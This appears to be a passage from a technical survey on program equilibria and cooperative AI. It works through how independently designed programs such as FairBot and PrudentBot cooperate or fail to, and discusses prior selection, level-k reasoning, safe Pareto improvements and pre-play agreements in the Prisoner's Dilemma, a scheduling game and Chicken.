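Meulemans and colleagues define new equilibria for agents with coupled beliefs. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent plays a best reply to its own beliefs, and nothing that happens contradicts those beliefs. In an embedded equilibrium, the agents also use the same rule to infer what an action they never take would imply about the others.

Mutual cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma can be an embedded equilibrium. Suppose both agents assign probability 1 − ε to mutual cooperation and ε to mutual defection, with ε shrinking to zero. An agent that considers defecting then expects the other to defect too, which would earn it 1 instead of 2. Mutual defection is also an embedded equilibrium under a different shared rule, because every Nash equilibrium is one if the rule makes the agents independent.

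The main convergence results assume a grain of truth, as Kalai and Lehrer's did. Agents in a repeated game who can see each other's actions get arbitrarily close to a subjective embedded equilibrium. If they all start with the same joint prior, their play also approaches that of an embedded equilibrium. Neither result guarantees cooperation. The identical agents who never stopped defecting because α was too low had also reached a subjective embedded equilibrium.

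Outside repeated games with known payoffs, subjective equilibrium rules out almost no behavior. Proposition 4.29 shows that in any environment, any set of deterministic policies is a subjective embedded equilibrium for some set of beliefs. Each agent only needs a dogmatic prior like Leike and Hutter's, which keeps it from ever testing the alternatives. This can happen to ordinary Bayesian agents too.

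Coupled beliefs can make the trap worse. An ordinary agent might avoid cooperating because it thinks the environment punishes cooperators. An agent with coupled beliefs can also think that cooperating would be evidence that it lives in a universe full of exploiters. It defects to avoid that evidence, and its counterpart may be an identical agent that defects for the same reason.

Such an agent needs to try actions that it believes are suboptimal. Thompson sampling does this, and the players in Wyeth and colleagues' work use it to reach approximate Nash equilibria in unknown games. But random exploration can also do lasting damage, even leaving the agent unable to affect anything. Meulemans and colleagues leave adapting Thompson sampling to agents with coupled beliefs for future work.

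## Whether two independent designers choose compatible programs

A coupled prior lets a designer treat their own choice as evidence about the other designer's, but it doesn't establish that the two programs will work together. We'll call the designers Ana and Ben. To check whether their programs are compatible, we have to work out what each would submit and then run the two programs against each other.

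### Three kinds of agreement

Two programs can have identical text, they can behave identically, or they can simply cooperate with each other.

CliqueBot cooperates only with programs whose text is identical to its own. Programs with different text can still behave identically, meaning that they choose the same action against every counterpart. Cooper and colleagues favour simulation-based programs partly because these treat behaviourally identical programs alike. FairBot and PrudentBot differ in both text and behaviour, since FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and PrudentBot doesn't. They are still compatible, because they cooperate with each other.

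In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ana and Ben only need their programs to be compatible, and stricter kinds of agreement don't guarantee this. For example, two DefectBots with identical source code earn only 1 each.

### When both designers write the same program

If Ana and Ben use the same prior, reference machine, payoffs and tie-breaking rule, and both calculate exactly, they will submit the same text without communicating, because the Prisoner's Dilemma is symmetric and they are solving the same problem. Even CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, would achieve mutual cooperation in this case.

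The rule for breaking ties can determine whether Ana and Ben's programs cooperate. In the five-program field of the worked example, PrudentBot has the highest possible average, 1.985, but a much cruder program has the same score. The crude program contains the texts of FairBot and PrudentBot, cooperates with those two texts and defects against everything else. It runs much faster than a proof search, so a tie-breaking rule that prefers fast programs would select it. But its own text isn't on its list, so if Ana and Ben both submit it, both programs defect and they get 1 each, even though they agreed about everything.

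A prior over all programs would break this tie because it gives the crude program some weight, so a version that also recognized its own copies would earn slightly more. But that weight is tiny, and a designer who rounds the averages will miss the difference.

Small differences can lead Ana and Ben to choose different program texts. Ana might count a program that never answers as a defector while Ben excludes it. Nobody can calculate V(p) exactly under a Solomonoff prior, so if Ana and Ben stop their approximations at different times, they use different weights. If the possible counterparts include the inverted FairBot, using a machine that shortens FairBot by one bit changes whether PrudentBot or DefectBot ranks first.

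### The worked example with two designers

Suppose Ana keeps the constant programs in her prior and submits PrudentBot. Ben assumes that nobody would enter a program that ignores its counterpart, so he excludes the constant programs and submits FairBot, the best program on the list against those that remain. Ana gives 97.7% of her prior's weight to programs that Ben excludes, but PrudentBot and FairBot still cooperate, and both designers get 2. The result is the same if Ben submits the improved FairBot that defects against the protector's exact text.

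Suppose Ana chooses DefectBot because it is simpler than PrudentBot and its average is only about 0.008 lower. FairBot finds no proof that DefectBot will cooperate, so it defects and both designers get 1.

Ana expected to lose a little and lost more than 100 times that amount. DefectBot trailed PrudentBot by so little only because her prior gave FairBot and PrudentBot a combined weight of 0.8%. If she had allowed even a 1% chance that the counterpart came from another designer who would submit one of those two programs, PrudentBot's lead would have more than doubled, to about 0.018.

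The next table, an original calculation, keeps Ana on PrudentBot and varies what Ben does. Ben chooses among the same five submissions as before.

| What Ben does differently | Ben submits | Ana's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | PrudentBot | 2 | 2 |
| Drops the constant programs | FairBot | 2 | 2 |
| Uses a machine that shortens the responsive programs by 6 bits | FairBot | 2 | 2 |
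| Gives up 0.008 for a simpler program | DefectBot | 1 | 1 |
| Adds the inverted FairBot | DefectBot | 1 | 1 |
| Drops the constant programs and adds TrollBot | CooperateBot | 3 | 0 |

A disagreement about the prior, whether large or small, does harm only if it leads a designer to choose a program outside the group whose members cooperate with one another.

### Counterparts that somebody chose

One objection to using a simplicity prior is that another designer chose the counterpart, probably after thinking about the same problem, and a random draw is a poor model of that choice.

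How poorly a simplicity prior describes the counterpart depends on who designed it. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld guessed that perhaps 30% of the programs in a tournament would fundamentally not work, for instance because they only look for a particular string in the opponent's code, and that very few would be sophisticated enough to test how an opponent treats CooperateBot. In such a tournament, a prior that puts a lot of weight on crude programs isn't absurd.

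Filan considered a program that checks whether someone designed the counterpart strategically, then plays like the simulating program if so and defects if not. He worried that different people would write the check differently and that one of them would get it wrong.

### Repeated best replies

Ana could keep the simplicity prior as a starting point. She would work out the best reply to the prior, then the best reply to that program, and so on. Economists call this level-k reasoning, where k is the number of steps. The rounds below are an original calculation using the five programs from the worked example.

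In round 1, PrudentBot is the best reply to the prior. In round 2, Ana expects to meet PrudentBot. No program can get more than 2 from it, and PrudentBot and FairBot both get 2, so the outcome depends on how she breaks the tie.

| Round | Ana keeps the previous program in a tie | Ana takes the shortest program in a tie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | PrudentBot | PrudentBot |
| 2 | PrudentBot | FairBot |
| 3 | PrudentBot | CooperateBot |
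| 4 | PrudentBot | DefectBot |
| 5 | PrudentBot | DefectBot |

The process settles once a program is a best reply to itself and the tie-breaking rule keeps it. If Ana breaks ties by keeping the previous program, it settles in round 2 on mutual cooperation. Cooperation eventually ends if ties go to the shorter program. FairBot replaces PrudentBot because it is shorter and does just as well against PrudentBot. CooperateBot then replaces FairBot for the same reason. DefectBot exploits CooperateBot and replaces it, and the process stays at mutual defection from then on.

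Under this rule, the outcome also depends on the round at which each designer stops. If one stops at round 1 and the other at round 2, their programs cooperate. If Ana stops at round 1 and Ben at round 3, Ana's PrudentBot defects against Ben's CooperateBot, so Ana gets 3 and Ben gets nothing.

Ana can avoid the problem by assuming in every round a 1% chance that the counterpart is drawn from the original prior. PrudentBot then scores about 0.005 higher than FairBot in round 2, because it still exploits the occasional CooperateBot. This removes the tie, and the process settles on PrudentBot.

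But the same precaution can also preserve a bad first choice. With the inverted FairBot in the field, DefectBot wins round 1 by 0.007. In round 2, PrudentBot and DefectBot both get 1 from DefectBot, so the result depends on the small remainder of the prior, and DefectBot wins again. Ana can avoid this by considering more submissions. PrudentBot with a special case for the inverted FairBot had the highest average in that field, and it cooperates with its own copies, so the process can start and end with that program.

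A gentler version lets programs spread through an imaginary population in proportion to their payoffs. Duclaux and colleagues show that this process, called replicator dynamics, can select cooperative program equilibria, and selects more cooperation when programs can learn more about one another. If the population starts with the weights of the worked example, PrudentBot always earns more than DefectBot, by the combined share of FairBots and PrudentBots. The ratio of PrudentBots to DefectBots therefore keeps rising, and DefectBot eventually dies out. This holds for any positive starting weights in the five-program field, though with the worked example's weights the ratio rises by only 0.4% in the first generation.

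Real programmers who revise their code in response to each other's may not follow either process. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had language models rewrite their programs after reading the opponent's previous one. They found that models told to deceive did not do much better than their opponents. They also cite an earlier study in which transparent reinforcement-learning agents failed to converge on cooperation.

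### Which separately written programs cooperate

If both designers want mutual cooperation, they don't have to choose the same method. FairBot, the relaxed PrudentBot and the simulating program can all cooperate with one another. Oesterheld shows that CIMCIC ("cooperate if my cooperation implies cooperation") can also cooperate with all three. It searches for a proof that if it cooperates, the counterpart will too.

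The proof for FairBot and the simulating program shows why such different methods fit together:

1. If FairBot can prove that the simulating program will cooperate, FairBot cooperates.
2. If FairBot cooperates, so does the simulating program, because it either cooperates outright or copies FairBot.
3. So if there is a proof that the simulating program will cooperate, it does cooperate.
4. By Löb's theorem, there is such a proof. FairBot finds it, and both cooperate.

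CIMCIC doesn't need Löb's theorem, because the statement it has to prove is step 2 with CIMCIC in FairBot's place.

The relaxed PrudentBot still works only with partners whose settings are compatible with its own. Suppose Ana's PrudentBot requires at least a 90% chance that its counterpart defects against DefectBot, and Ben submits a simulating program with ε set to 0.2. Ben's program defects against DefectBot only 80% of the time, so Ana's program defects against it. Ana gets 1.4 and Ben gets 0.8, although either setting would have worked with a slightly different partner.

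Proof-based programs can also fail to match in less visible ways. Filan points out that if one designer uses a stronger proof system than the other, the weaker program may be unable to prove what the stronger one will do. The statement a program tries to prove also matters. Suppose two programs each defect only if they can prove that the other will defect, and otherwise cooperate. This rule may seem generous, but Löb's theorem applies in the same way when cooperation and defection are swapped, so the programs prove that they will both defect.

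Duclaux and colleagues used a transposition argument to settle the open problem of what happens when this generous program meets FairBot. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" turns each program into the other. So if both search equally far, FairBot finds a proof that the generous program will cooperate exactly when the generous program finds a proof that FairBot will defect. They can't both find proofs, because FairBot would then cooperate and the second proof would be false. Therefore neither finds one, FairBot defects, and the generous program cooperates, which gives the generous program's designer 0.

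### When the designers want different outcomes

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Ana and Ben can agree that 2 each is a good result. DiGiovanni and colleagues use a game in which Ana and Ben would not agree on a good result. Two assistants each choose one of three slots for a meeting, which takes place only if they choose the same slot. Otherwise, Ana and Ben both get 0.

| Slot that both choose | Ana's payoff | Ben's payoff |
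|---|---|---|
| Slot 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Slot 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Slot 3 | 1 | 1 |

Meeting in slot 1 or slot 2 is efficient, meaning that no other outcome makes one player better off without making the other worse off. Ana prefers slot 1 and Ben prefers slot 2.

In this original example, each designer's prior contains four programs, and each designer submits one of them. Two are stubborn, with one always playing slot 1 and the other always playing slot 2. The other two, Default-1 and Default-2, are flexible. Default-1 plays slot 2 against the exact text of the program that always plays slot 2, and slot 1 against everything else. Default-2 plays slot 1 against the exact text of the program that always plays slot 1, and slot 2 against everything else. The stubborn programs take 4 bits each and the flexible ones at least 9, so stubborn counterparts are much more likely, and a designer does better by submitting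 a flexible program that matches their slot.

Ana and Ben must still choose between the two defaults. Against a flexible counterpart, Default-1 gives Ana 3 if the counterpart is also Default-1 and nothing otherwise, while Default-2 gives her 1 if the counterpart is Default-2. So she submits Default-1 unless Default-2 is more than three times as likely, a difference of about 1.6 bits in program length. Ben submits Default-2 unless Default-1 is more than three times as likely. A machine that makes one default two bits shorter than the other can therefore change a designer's choice.

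| Which default is two bits shorter | Ana submits | Ben submits | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default-1, on both machines | Default-1 | Default-1 | 3, 1 |
| Neither, on either machine | Default-1 | Default-2 | 0, 0 |
| Default-1 on Ana's machine, Default-2 on Ben's | Default-1 | Default-2 | 0, 0 |
| Default-2 on Ana's machine, Default-1 on Ben's | Default-2 | Default-1 | 0, 0 |

If each designer's machine makes the outcome they prefer shorter to describe, both demand their own slot and the meeting never happens. Sharing a machine prevents this only if the machine favours one side strongly enough to make the other give in, and Ben has no obvious reason to accept one that makes him give in. A longer program could also recognize the rival default and accept it, but two such programs would still need to agree on a default when they met.

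*Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (Clifton, 2020) describes the same difficulty for AI systems that separate developers build. Ideally, the systems would produce outcomes that all the developers consider fair, and no developer would gain by deploying a different system. One obstacle is that there are usually many equilibria, so each system may play its part in a different one. Another is that there are many reasonable priors, and the systems may not share one.

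Clifton's example of the prior selection problem involves a threat. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the target loses 10 by giving in and 100 if the threat is carried out. It gives in if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that the threatener has committed to carrying out the threat. The threatener believes the target puts this chance at 30%, so it commits and makes the threat. But the target puts the chance at 5%, so it refuses and the threat is carried out, the worst outcome for both. If both sides had known they shared a prior, the threatener would have foreseen the refusal.

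Evidence won't necessarily lead the two sides to agree. In *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings*, Clifton discusses cases in which several models of another agent fit the same data, so mistaken beliefs about that agent can persist. Averaging the two sides' stated beliefs doesn't work, because the target of a threat would understate its belief that the threat was real. Clifton suggests that developers could agree in advance on a way of scoring beliefs against data that both sides can see, and use it only when the stakes are high. They would have much less to agree on than if they coordinated on whole systems, but they would still need to talk.

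### Renegotiation without a shared prior

Some remedies work whatever the designers believe. A safe Pareto improvement changes the players' programs so that, whatever the original programs were, nobody ends up worse off and sometimes somebody ends up better off. The renegotiation routine of DiGiovanni and colleagues is one example. In the scheduling game, Ana and Ben could both add a routine that replaces every mismatch with slot 3. Their defaults would then earn them 1 each instead of 0. Neither needs to know how likely a mismatch is, because the routine improves every mismatch and leaves other outcomes unchanged.

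But both routines have to propose the same replacement. Ana might prefer to turn every mismatch into slot 1, and the original bargaining problem would return as a disagreement about how to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting programs accept a whole set of outcomes:

1. Each program works out what the two default programs would do.
2. If that result is inefficient, each program lists the improvements it would accept. The list can depend on how the other program chooses its own.
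3. If the lists overlap, a selection rule picks an outcome from the overlap that no other outcome in it improves on. If not, the programs play their defaults.

They prove that, under certain assumptions, each player is always willing to use a program that guarantees at least the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling game, that payoff is 1 for each player. The result holds because Ana can add outcomes to her list that raise Ben's payoff to 1 and no higher. These give Ben no leverage, since he would get 1 even in slot 1, the meeting Ana likes best. Her list has to be conditional so that she can offer these outcomes only where she would otherwise do worse, and not to a counterpart who would have accepted slot 1.

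The assumptions are weaker than a shared prior but still substantial. Each player must be certain that counterparts won't punish the use of the routine, and a Solomonoff prior rules out that certainty. Each must also be certain that if a counterpart responds to the extra outcomes, it will do so only by accepting some of them. When two programs have the same expected payoff, players must prefer the one that accepts more outcomes. The programs must be able to recognize each other's routines in the source code, so they partly depend on text, as CliqueBot does. Players must also use the same selection rule, though DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that nobody has a reason to bargain over it, much as with the choice of programming language.

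Even if all this holds, the guarantee may not improve. DiGiovanni and colleagues consider players who renegotiate for many rounds and must improve the outcome in each one. Each player may believe the other will concede almost everything in the last round, and so offer very little until then. If both do this, they end up barely above the guaranteed minimum.

The guarantee doesn't help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The outcome in which Ana cooperates and Ben defects is efficient, because every other outcome gives Ben less than 3. Ana's lowest efficient payoff is therefore 0, which is less than the 1 she gets from mutual defection. If Ana submits DefectBot and Ben submits FairBot, both with the routine, they may still renegotiate from 1 each to 2 each, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

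### Agreements made before play

Designers who can sign a binding agreement before they play can also use a method that Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) propose in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*. The players first play a token game, in which they only announce actions, and the agreement specifies what they will then do in the real game for each pair of announcements. The method assumes that players ignore actions that are always worse than some other action, and that they play two games with the same strategic structure in the same way.

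*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, in which each player wants to dare while the other swerves.

| | Dare | Swerve |
|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

Player 2 also has a third action, conceding, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 a payoff of 0. Without the agreement, player 2 would never concede, because swerving always gives them a higher payoff. Under the agreement, if the announcements are "dare" and "swerve", player 2 concedes and player 1 gives them 3 of the 8, so they get 5 and 3 instead of 5 and 1. Similar promises turn every payoff v in the table into 0.5v + 2.5. A crash now gives each player −2 instead of −9, and neither player does worse in any cell.

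The new game is a rescaled copy of the old one, so the players have no reason to play it differently. Each can still believe that the other will swerve. They don't have to agree about what would have happened, or even reveal what they think.

This approach can't help in the scheduling game. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that in a two-player game, a rescaled copy without payments is impossible if the actions that players might reasonably choose lead to two different efficient payoff pairs, as they do here with slots 1 and 2. Payments between the players don't help either, because both slots produce the highest possible total, 4, but divide it differently. Any change that raised one player's payoff in either slot would have to lower the other's.

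An outside party can get around this. Ana and Ben agree to meet in slot 1 whatever they announce, and to settle up so that each gets the payoff their announcements would have earned. After a mismatch, this leaves a surplus of 4 units. They sell the right to any surplus in advance and split the price. If a buyer thinks there is a 50% chance of a mismatch and otherwise expects them to match on slot 1 or 2, the right is worth 2, so Ana and Ben gain 1 each. Only the buyer needs beliefs about how they will play. The buyer must have no influence over their play, and Ana and Ben must not learn anything from the price before they announce their slots.

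Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested their methods on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Payments made token games useful in many more of these games, but made it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to adopt, since any payment to one player comes from the other.
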